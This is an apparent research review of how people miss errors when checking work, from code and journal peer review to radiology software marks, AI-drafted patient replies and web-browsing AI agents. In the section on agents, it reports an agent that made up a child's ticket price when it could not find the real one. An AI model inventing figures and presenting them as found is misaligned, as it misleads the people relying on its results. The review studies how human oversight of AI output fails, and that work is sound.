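The odds of finding the shipping bug were 1.4 times as high when it was in the first file, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.35). This doesn't rule out an effect of position, because a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 3.1. That range includes the discount bug's odds ratio of 2.75, so the experiment can't establish that position matters for one kind of bug and not the other.

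It plausibly might, because the two bugs take different work to find. A programmer can recognise a missing "break" without understanding what the code is for, and one participant who found it habitually checked for them. To find the discount bug, a programmer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. A programmer who is getting tired could easily skip that comparison. The wrong heart-rate threshold in claim 9 of the hospital's AI report is an error of this second kind.

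The participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. Many seem to have reached the last file but spent less time on it, although a file can be on the screen while nobody is reading it. When the researchers showed them the bugs afterwards, about three-quarters said that the bugs' position had not affected whether they found them.

The experiment probably understates how badly people do in a long review. Its five files had about 50 lines each, and the researchers kept the task short so that people wouldn't drop out. Even so, only 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment remained after the researchers excluded those who didn't finish and those who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review. The results therefore leave out the people who gave up soonest.

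### What later bug fixes can show

If reviewers miss more bugs in later files, programmers should have to fix those files more often afterwards. Rahman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They checked 756,814 cases in which a file changed again in a later pull request to see whether the next change was a bug fix. They identified bug fixes mostly by searching programmers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash".

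Of the files that had been first in their pull request, 56.7% had a bug fix as their next change, compared with 61.5% of those in position 30. With so many files, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the association is tiny. Files that later needed a fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others (Cohen's d = 0.04).

This is weak evidence that position causes reviewers to miss bugs. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison is also between very large pull requests and pull requests of all sizes. Size was much more strongly associated with bug fixes than position was. The share was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten and above 59% for those with more than 20. A fairer test would compare the first and last files of pull requests of the same size.

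Alphabetical order also groups files by what they do, because programmers tend to give similar files similar names. Rahman and colleagues point out that files near the top may more often contain core code, which many other files depend on and which tends to have more bugs. Extra bugs in these early files could hide part of a real position effect, while other naming habits could exaggerate it. The researchers did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often programmers changed it.

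A later fix also does not prove that the reviewer missed something. The bug may have existed before the pull request she reviewed, or a developer may have changed the code to meet a new requirement.

Reviewers don't always read files in alphabetical order. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) studied 23,241 pull requests and found that in 44.6% of them the reviewer jumped back up the file list at least once to leave a comment. Some reviewers started with the largest edits, and others with the tests. Those who jumped around commented on a larger share of the files. Choosing their own order may have made their reviews more thorough, but reviewers who comment on more files also have more chances to jump back.

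Rahman and colleagues also found that each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%. This figure concerns the size of the pull request, not the file's position in it. Ten extra files would lower the odds by 60% (1 − 0.913¹⁰), so a file with a 50% chance of a comment in a two-file pull request would have a 29% chance in one with 12 files. Reviewers may be spreading a fixed amount of effort over more files, but large pull requests may also contain more trivial edits that need no comment, such as renaming something everywhere it appears.

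### Spelling mistakes and mistakes of meaning

The two planted bugs differ in the same way as errors in proofreading. A reader can spot a misspelled word by looking at the word alone, but to spot a wrong date or a conclusion that doesn't follow, they have to check it against something they remember or look up.

Practice may help reviewers much more with surface errors than with problems in the text as a whole. In *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, university students of English looked for problems in sample texts at the start and end of a one-semester writing course that trained them to review one another's work. By the end, they found more surface errors and wrongly marked far fewer correct passages, which suggests they had become better at detecting errors, not just more willing to report them. But they got no better at noticing problems with the text as a whole.

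The study measured what the students learned, not whether finding one mistake made them overlook the next. It is still relevant to reviewers of AI reports because AI systems rarely misspell words. If people learn to proofread mainly by catching surface errors, they may find nothing in a long, cleanly written AI report even when its numbers are wrong.

### Nine planted errors, about three found

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors since the 1990s. In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied caught two errors on average. Nobody caught more than five, and 16% caught none.

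A later, larger trial at the same journal tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published papers on clinical trials, removed the authors' names, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 reviewers read the first paper. One group then attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-study package, and a third received no training. Two to three months later, those who had returned a review received the second paper, and the third followed about six months after that.

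In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors. This may overstate how well reviewers in general do, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

| Average major errors found, of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
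|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers catch about one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about six. By the third paper the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The trained reviewers generally didn't spend longer on the papers, so extra time doesn't explain the improvement. They were also more willing to reject the second paper, with 92% of the self-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommending rejection, compared with 76% of those without training. Without a count of mistaken criticisms, we can't tell whether training made reviewers better at recognising errors or just readier to criticise.

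Other reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging. Cochrane, which reviews health research, pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the published papers were. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found that training affected neither the quality of reviews nor the time people spent on them.

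A low hit rate in these trials doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers failed to notice the other errors. Journals ask for an opinion of the paper, not a complete list of its faults, and reviewers differ in what they choose to raise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) broke down the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals into separate criticisms. On average, one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points that another raised about the same paper. But some reviewers do skip the essentials. American Scientist's *A Troubled Tradition* describes another test with planted flaws, by Nylenna and colleagues, in which reviewers scored an average of 1.7 out of 4 and more than a third made no comment on the methods.

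### Stopping once there are grounds for rejection

One serious flaw can be enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds one has little reason to look for the other eight. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some of their reviewers had stopped once they'd found enough to reject the paper.

Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. More than 60% of them caught the biased randomisation, a fault in how the trial assigned people to groups, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. We would expect this difference even if the reviewers who recommended rejection had stopped early, because finding serious errors leads people to reject a paper.

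The average number of errors caught can be the same whether or not reviewers stop early. If each reviewer reads the whole paper and has a 30% chance of catching each of the nine errors, she will catch 2.7 on average. If she instead has a 40% chance but stops at her third error and recommends rejection, she will also catch about 2.7 on average. About 77% of these reviewers would reach three errors and reject the paper, and they would report more errors than the rest even though they all stopped early.

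The two cases predict different spreads in the number of errors reported. Among the reviewers who read to the end, 27% would report four or more errors, while none of those who stopped at three would. In the 1998 trial nobody found more than five of the eight errors, but this could have happened without early stopping. If every reviewer had a 25% chance of catching each error, only about one in 221 would have found six or more.

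To find out whether the first serious error makes reviewers stop looking, researchers would have to correct it in half of the copies, as radiologists did when they compared chest films with and without a nodule. If reviewers caught more of the remaining errors in the corrected copies, the serious error must have made them miss some in the uncorrected ones.

The code experiment comes a little closer to a test, because Fregnan and colleagues checked whether finding one bug was related to finding the other, and found no relation (p = 0.89). In their counts, 26 of the 60 participants who found the bug in the first file (43%) also found the one in the last file, compared with 16 of the 46 who missed the first bug (35%).

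People who had found a bug did slightly better on the next one, the opposite of what satisfaction of search predicts. The gap of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. Careful reviewers are also more likely to find both bugs, which could hide some harm from finding the first. Nobody reviewed the same files with the first bug removed. Fregnan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a colleague's comment about one bug did not make reviewers overlook other bugs.

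Code reviewers and journal reviewers have different reasons to keep looking after they find an error. A programmer who finds a bug expects her colleague to fix it and merge the code, so any bug she misses may end up in the software. A journal reviewer who recommends rejection may never see the paper again. The hospital's reviewer could be in either position, depending on whether she intends to correct the AI report or send it back.

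### A welcome result

Reviewers may also look less hard for errors when they like a paper's conclusion. Emerson and colleagues tested this by submitting a made-up clinical trial to two orthopaedic journals in two versions. One version had a positive result, and the other found no difference between the treatments. The two were otherwise the same, and each contained five subtle planted errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*.

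The European Association of Science Editors' summary *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that the 210 reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication and found fewer errors in it. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* gives the averages as 0.41 errors found in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, so reviewers caught about 8% and 17% of the errors, respectively. They also scored the positive version's methods higher, although the methods sections were identical.

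This trial is the closest manuscript research comes to the case of a reviewer who has just confirmed an AI report's conclusion, and the effect is large. But the reviewers had not confirmed anything; they had read a result that they may have found more interesting or believable. Unlike an AI report's correct conclusion, the positive result was also not evidence that the work behind it was sound.

We can't tell from the averages why reviewers caught fewer errors in the positive version. They may have read it less closely, or noticed the errors and excused them, as people seem to do with bad arguments for conclusions they believe. Or they may have been as thorough as usual, while reviewers of the no-difference version were unusually thorough because they had already decided that a paper with no positive result wasn't worth publishing and were looking for reasons to reject it. Some flaws are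 also more serious when a trial finds no difference. For example, a trial with too few patients could have missed a real benefit.

An older experiment suggests that reviewers differ in which results they welcome. In *Publication Prejudices*, 75 journal reviewers judged manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results. They were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. A doctor on the hospital committee who already wanted to lend out heart monitors might therefore check a favourable AI report less closely than a colleague who opposed the idea.

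### Which trigger the evidence supports

These studies give much more support to some of the three ways a reviewer might miss an error than to others. The table's right-hand column gives a comparison that would make the evidence more conclusive.

| What comes before the missed error | Closest evidence | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding another error | Fregnan and colleagues saw no sign of an effect in code; Schroter and colleagues suspected one in manuscripts | Repair the first error for half of the reviewers |
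| A welcome conclusion | Emerson and colleagues' reviewers found half as many errors in the positive version | Record what reviewers read and count their mistaken criticisms |
| A stretch of earlier text | Fregnan and colleagues' participants found the discount bug less often in the last file | Give some reviewers the last file first, with the same bug in it, and record their reading order |

Fregnan and colleagues have already made most of the last comparison, so the evidence for a decline with length is the most secure, at least for one bug. In their data, the decline also doesn't seem to depend on finding something first. Of the 24 participants who missed the shipping bug in the first file and had the discount bug in the last, only seven (29%) found the discount bug, compared with 61% of the people who had it in their first file. Those 24 were probably less careful than average, which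 accounts for some of the gap, but satisfaction with finding the shipping bug can't account for any of it, because they hadn't found it.

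## When a tool or colleague has already marked some errors

Suppose software highlights the incorrect heart-rate threshold in claim 9 before the hospital's reviewer opens the AI report on heart monitors. She now has a first error without having searched for it, but claims 24 and 35 are also wrong and are unmarked. She might take the highlight as a warning about the whole report, or she might check little beyond the highlighted claim. Experiments with medical images, code and transcripts have found some support for both reactions.

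### Marks on X-rays and scans

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas of a medical image for the reader to inspect. If the effort of finding one abnormality causes readers to miss a second, software that finds the first for them should help.

Researchers tested this with 16 readers and 57 chest X-rays, each shown once with an added nodule and once without. They simulated the software so that it always marked the nodule and nothing else. Readers reported more of the nodules than in an earlier experiment without marks. But they detected other abnormalities less accurately when a nodule was marked, and this drop did not differ significantly from the one in the earlier experiment (p = 0.52). They also seemed more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p = 0.052), which may mean they searched less.

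In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues cite a later experiment as a possible exception. In it, 15 residents and fellows read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of which had subtle nodules. Marks on the nodules made readers much better at detecting them and no worse at detecting other abnormalities.

The two results conflict less than they seem. The marks on the X-rays pointed to the added nodule, and the researchers measured what readers missed elsewhere, whereas the marks on the CT scans pointed to the nodules that readers tended to miss. The CT readers also showed no satisfaction-of-search effect without marks, so there was none for the marks to remove. Encouragingly, they kept finding the unmarked abnormalities, but they read the marked scans in a repeat session, and practice could have hidden a small loss.

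Making some areas of an image stand out can also do harm. Radiologists sometimes inject a dye that shows up brightly on X-rays and outlines possible abnormalities. Adamo and colleagues report that satisfaction of search was worse on these images than on X-rays without the dye. The researchers who found this suspected that the bright areas drew readers' attention away from abnormalities in the duller areas.

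A British evaluation of mammography software, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, gives more direct evidence about unmarked abnormalities. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without the software. Researchers later analysed 2,889 of the readers' reports on the cancer cases. When the software marked a cancer, readers became more likely to detect it, especially if the cancer was subtle and the reader was less accurate than most. Readers became less likely to detect features of a cancer that the software left unmarked.

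Today's AI readers are more accurate, but there is little evidence about how they affect radiologists' search for abnormalities the AI leaves unmarked. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that many studies have measured accuracy and reading time with AI assistance, but few have measured where radiologists look.

### One comment or a whole review

Programmers often see their colleagues' comments on code before they review it themselves. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, expected a comment about one bug to make reviewers overlook bugs of other types, as perceptual set theory would predict. They asked 85 people, mostly programmers, to review one of two short programs. Each program had three bugs, two of the same type and one of another. About half of the participants saw an existing comment that pointed out one of the two bugs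 of the same type.

One type of bug crashed the program when a value was missing, and the other made it return a wrong result. The table shows how many people found each of the remaining bugs.

| Remaining bug | With a comment | Without a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1: missing value (same type as the comment) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Program 1: wrong result (other type) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
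| Program 2: wrong result (same type as the comment) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Program 2: missing value (other type) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The only clear effect was in the first row. Reviewers rarely check for that bug, because they assume that the calling code will supply a proper value. The comment seems to have reminded them to look for it. In the second program, the comment was about a type of bug they already looked for, and it made no significant difference.

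Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. The evidence that they don't distract is weaker. Across both programs, 63% of people with a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those without. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 11. So the experiment rules out a very large distraction effect, but not a smaller one that would still matter in practice.

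An AI-written review had a less welcome effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews. They did a third from scratch, a third starting with a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), and a third starting with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that last review themselves but told the developers that it was automatic.

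| | From scratch | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, yet developers who started with them did no better than those who started without them. If they kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments, they found only another 8% of the planted problems, or about one in seven of those ChatGPT had missed.

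This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. The problems ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, so one in seven isn't directly comparable with the 50% that developers found from scratch. A fair comparison would need to measure how often people without an AI review found those same problems.

However, the lines of code in the table support the idea that the AI reviews steered people. Each review covered about as much code as before, but the places that different developers commented on overlapped more. The extra problems they reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted problems and 1.6 for the other problems that ChatGPT raised.

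The developers took longer on average to write reviews with AI help, although the difference could be due to chance. They spent some of the time reading and checking the AI's comments, so the total time doesn't show how much attention they had left for the rest. The same is true of radiologists who spend time on a first abnormality. The developers did not feel significantly more confident in the reviews they had written with AI help.

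The experiment was small. The estimated odds of catching a planted problem were almost the same with ChatGPT's review as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double.

A colleague's comment reminded people to look for more, while ChatGPT's review seemed to narrow their search. One possible reason is that reviewers may see a single comment as the start of a review and a list of nine problems as a finished one. Another possible reason is that Spadini and colleagues explicitly asked participants to continue the review and find as many bugs as they could. Nobody has compared one comment with nine on the same code, so the first explanation remains a guess.

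### Underlined words in transcripts and translations

Speech-recognition software gives each word in a transcript a confidence score, and an editing program can use the scores to highlight the words most likely to be wrong. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) points out that this method highlights some correct words and misses some wrong ones. Early studies found that the scores were unreliable or did little to help users.

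In one of the early experiments it cites, underlining doubtful words did not make people faster or more accurate overall at detecting errors. Compared with when nothing was underlined, people found more of the errors that the software had underlined but fewer of the errors it had not underlined.

This is the clearest evidence that marks can draw people's attention away from unmarked errors in text. It also shows why the overall hit rate is a poor test of a marking tool, since a gain on marked errors can cancel out a loss on unmarked ones. If the marked errors are mostly trivial and the unmarked ones serious, the text could end up worse even if the reviewer catches as many errors as they would without the marks.

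*QE4PE* (2025) tested error highlights with professional editors who were correcting machine translations. Some highlights came from software and others from people. The human-made highlights brought only limited gains over the automatic ones, and the editors perceived no difference between them. How much the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and how fast the editor worked.

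More accurate highlights may therefore matter less in translation than in transcripts, perhaps because an editor has to compare every sentence with the original whether or not anything in it is highlighted. The reviewer of the heart-monitor report can more easily skip a claim, because checking it means opening another document.

### How many errors the marks cover

Reviewers can reasonably check unmarked claims last or less closely. If a tool marks most errors, a claim it leaves unmarked is less likely to be wrong.

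Suppose that 7.5% of claims are wrong, as in the heart-monitor report, and that a reviewer working without marks finds half of the errors. When a tool has marked some claims, she accepts every mark, and the tool marks only claims that are wrong. The table compares a reviewer who still finds half of the unmarked errors with one who finds only one in seven, roughly the rate in the code experiment.

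| Errors the tool marks | Chance that an unmarked claim is wrong | Errors caught if she still finds half of the rest | Errors caught if she finds one in seven of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 55% | 23% |
| 42% | 4.5% | 71% | 50% |
| 72% | 2.2% | 86% | 76% |

A reviewer who relied on a tool that marks only 10% of errors could do much worse than she would alone, catching 23% of the errors instead of half. A tool that marks 72% helps her even if she hardly searches for the rest, but she then misses 24% of the errors, compared with 14% if she searched fully.

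All three rates in the first column come from research on AI code review. The lowest is from *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), in which ChatGPT-4 reviewed 240 sets of code changes. It recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers had, but found only 10% of the problems they had raised. A long list of marks therefore doesn't mean that the list is complete.

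Newer systems mark far more errors. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 sets of changes to public software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in its five most serious comments, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

Some kinds of error are more likely than others to remain unmarked. Yang and colleagues found that the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the changes went into the software, but 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. AI reviewers did worse on large sets of changes and on bugs that required knowledge of distant parts of the code. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private software, where reviewers more often need such knowledge.

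Medical software shows a similar pattern. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, an AI system marked 42 of 45 distinct abnormalities on chest X-rays (93%), but only 10 of 20 obscure ones. At least one doctor found 12 of the 13 abnormalities it left unmarked. Those 12 were therefore visible, though a doctor working alone might not have found most of them. The doctors also rejected some correct marks. When the software marked abnormalities they had missed at first, they accepted 78 of 117 marks (67%).

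So the table is probably too optimistic about both kinds of reviewer. Reviewers dismiss some of the correct marks, and the errors a tool leaves unmarked tend to be harder to find than average. For example, a tool that checks numbers might flag the heart-rate threshold in claim 9 but miss that claim 24 puts a recommendation in the wrong class.

A reviewer can adjust her search sensibly only if she knows roughly how much the marks cover. The tool's recommendations may matter too. In the experiments in *The message matters*, changes to the software's recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) links early stopping to how relevant such cues are to the search. People might therefore leave the unmarked parts sooner when they have good reason to trust the tool.

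### Searching before seeing the marks

One way to keep the marks from influencing a reviewer's search is to hide them until she has finished it. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that US regulators require this for digital mammograms. It adds that radiologists must not dismiss a finding just because the software didn't mark it.

It also describes a mammography study in which radiologists would have missed nine of the lesions they found if they had looked only at the software's marks. The software detected 40 of 49 lesions and the radiologist 41. Using both increased the number of cancers found by eight, or 19.5%. Radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks, so they had little reason to rely on it. They might search less independently with a modern system that is usually right.

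Searching before seeing the marks takes longer. AuntMinnie's *Decade of lung CAD brings insight but little daily use* cites a study in which readers took 210 seconds per case and detected 72% of abnormalities when they saw the marks after their own search, compared with 132 seconds and 70% when they saw them from the start. The small difference in detection may understate the benefit of searching first, because these totals combine marked and unmarked abnormalities. The transcript experiment showed that totals can be similar even when reviewers find fewer of the unmarked errors.

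Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers see an AI review only after finishing their own, though they did not test that order. Spadini and colleagues saw no reason to hide other reviewers' comments, since their participants benefited from the reminder. But a reminder can still help after a reviewer has finished her own check. If the software shows the hospital's reviewer the wrong threshold in claim 9 at that point, she can go back over the other numbers in the AI report.

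## How many errors people catch in AI drafts

Most AI drafts reach their reviewer with no errors marked. In experiments, people checking unmarked AI work usually caught between a third and two-thirds of the errors. Few researchers recorded when the reviewers stopped looking, so these experiments are better evidence that people miss errors than of why they do.

### Replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained an error. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one physician addressed all four errors.

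Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The other attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. Only five physicians flagged that error.

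Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft without properly fixing the error. Those four clearly did more than approve the draft as written. It is harder to tell how carefully the physicians who changed nothing read the draft, because someone who reads carefully and sees nothing wrong also sends it unedited.

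The physicians did no better on the two drafts that overlooked an emergency, where the main message was wrong. They should have done better on these if a sound main message is what makes people less careful. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But there were only four errors, and the emergencies may have been harder to recognise than the other two.

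Biro and colleagues suspected automation complacency, since most drafts were fine and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI. They couldn't test this because they did not vary the share of faulty drafts. Neither summary mentions warning the physicians that some drafts were wrong.

Clinicians may treat drafts differently in real work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. That makes errors less likely to go out unedited, but the drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so many of the edits may have been made just to shorten them.

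Human review sometimes works much better than it did for Biro's physicians. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, and a doctor who checks her own dictation already knows what the note should say.

The same review suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something isn't there. AI reviewers also have more trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single flaw. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

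### Doubts about an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating.

The researchers had replaced 34 of the 120 AI scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale, and later excluded eight of these as invalid tests. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not say they had planted errors.

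The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the expert rated her agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5, so an expert who hesitated and chose 3 was counted as missing it. Counting a 3 as a catch would have raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

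Experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. That was usually not a mistake in this experiment, because an expert who had already given a video a 4 and doubted the AI's 1 should keep the 4. Experts made the harmful kind of revision, towards the planted score, in only about 11 of 312 opportunities.

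Someone checking a draft has no earlier rating of her own to return to. If the hospital's reviewer doubts the heart-rate threshold in claim 9 but doesn't correct it, the wrong number goes to the committee.

The experts had to respond to every score, so they could not miss an error by stopping before they reached it, but they could respond without going back to the video. Some also lacked the necessary knowledge. One video put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the video's explanation when they rated it on their own.

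### The source, a few passages or an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how the evidence people see affects which errors they catch. They recruited 162 members of the public to check AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering points such as where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong; the researchers had asked a model to write plausible but incorrect ones. Participants knew they had to judge whether each answer was right.

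A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the rest saw an explanation from a second AI.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
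| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Correct judgements consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers caught, while acceptances consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers missed. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers, which leaves

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (hit rate − miss rate).

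For the full article, the difference is 14.2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.3 gives a gap of 47 points between the share of wrong answers people caught and the share they missed, so they caught about 74%.

People who saw the AI explanation saved 20 seconds but caught far fewer of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups because people who saw the explanation also rejected fewer right answers, which were more common than wrong ones.

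These rates give a d′ of 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. This suggests that the explanation hardly affected people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but made them demand more evidence before rejecting an answer.

A simpler possibility, though, is that much of the 41% was due to the second AI. The people who saw its explanation could not open the article, so when the explanation supported a wrong answer, they could judge it by little except whether it sounded plausible. Sometimes the second AI explained that the answer was wrong, which must have made the error easy to catch.

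The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation and somewhat more accurate than those with the passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. A few passages may be enough to check a number, but not a claim that draws on several parts of a document.

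The hit rates in the table describe only people who at least looked at the evidence, so this experiment can't show how often people skip checks. Irons and colleagues discarded responses from participants who never opened the article, or who looked at fewer than four of the five passages or explanations. They also discarded any article that someone finished in under 30 seconds.

### Agents whose steps seem reasonable

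AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites or writing and testing code, so people have more to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser.

In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and two-thirds were wrong. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the question's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of these differences.

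Here the main answer was wrong, so participants could not have relaxed after confirming a correct conclusion. The agent's steps reassured them instead. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable or resembled what they would have done. The flowchart, which emphasized the process, had the lowest hit rate.

In the first study, some participants noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the agent was not using the official website for ticket prices, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The agent also made up a child's ticket price for six participants because it couldn't find the real one. Three of them noticed, but none reached the right total.

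For the third study, the researchers designed a display that combined the list of requirements with better access to the steps. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people who used the old display.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic tests in two of each participant's six tasks. The instructions said the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they were highly confident four times out of five.

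Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that they stopped looking early when they missed it.

Keyboard records show that participants were not typing for about 43% of the time when they missed the defect and 62% when they caught it. Multiplying by the average times gives roughly 2.5 and 6.7 minutes without typing, so most of the extra time was not spent typing corrections. Participants may have been reading the code more carefully, or just waiting for the agent to repair it.

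The same experiment weakly suggests that people catch more hidden defects just after seeing an error. Each participant also had two tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the tests. Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one of these failures, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This result is the opposite of satisfaction of search, since an error in one piece of work seems to have made people look harder at the next. But it is based on 35 tasks. Overall, participants caught about the same share of hidden defects before encountering a visible failure (39%) as after (40%). The visible failure was also in a different piece of code, so it couldn't have given them a reason to stop reading the current one.

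*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by one group of agents. These percentages aren't comparable to the other hit rates in this section because the agents caught many errors themselves, which left fewer for the person to find. Nobody had planted errors, either, so the researchers could not count those that everyone missed.

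### What people say and what they do

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said "always". One of those who didn't check explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

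Respondents meant different things by "checking." A quarter said they compared results with other sources, while some reviewed the grammar or tone. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checking only those results would catch an absurd answer, but not the wrong date in claim 35 of the heart-monitor report.

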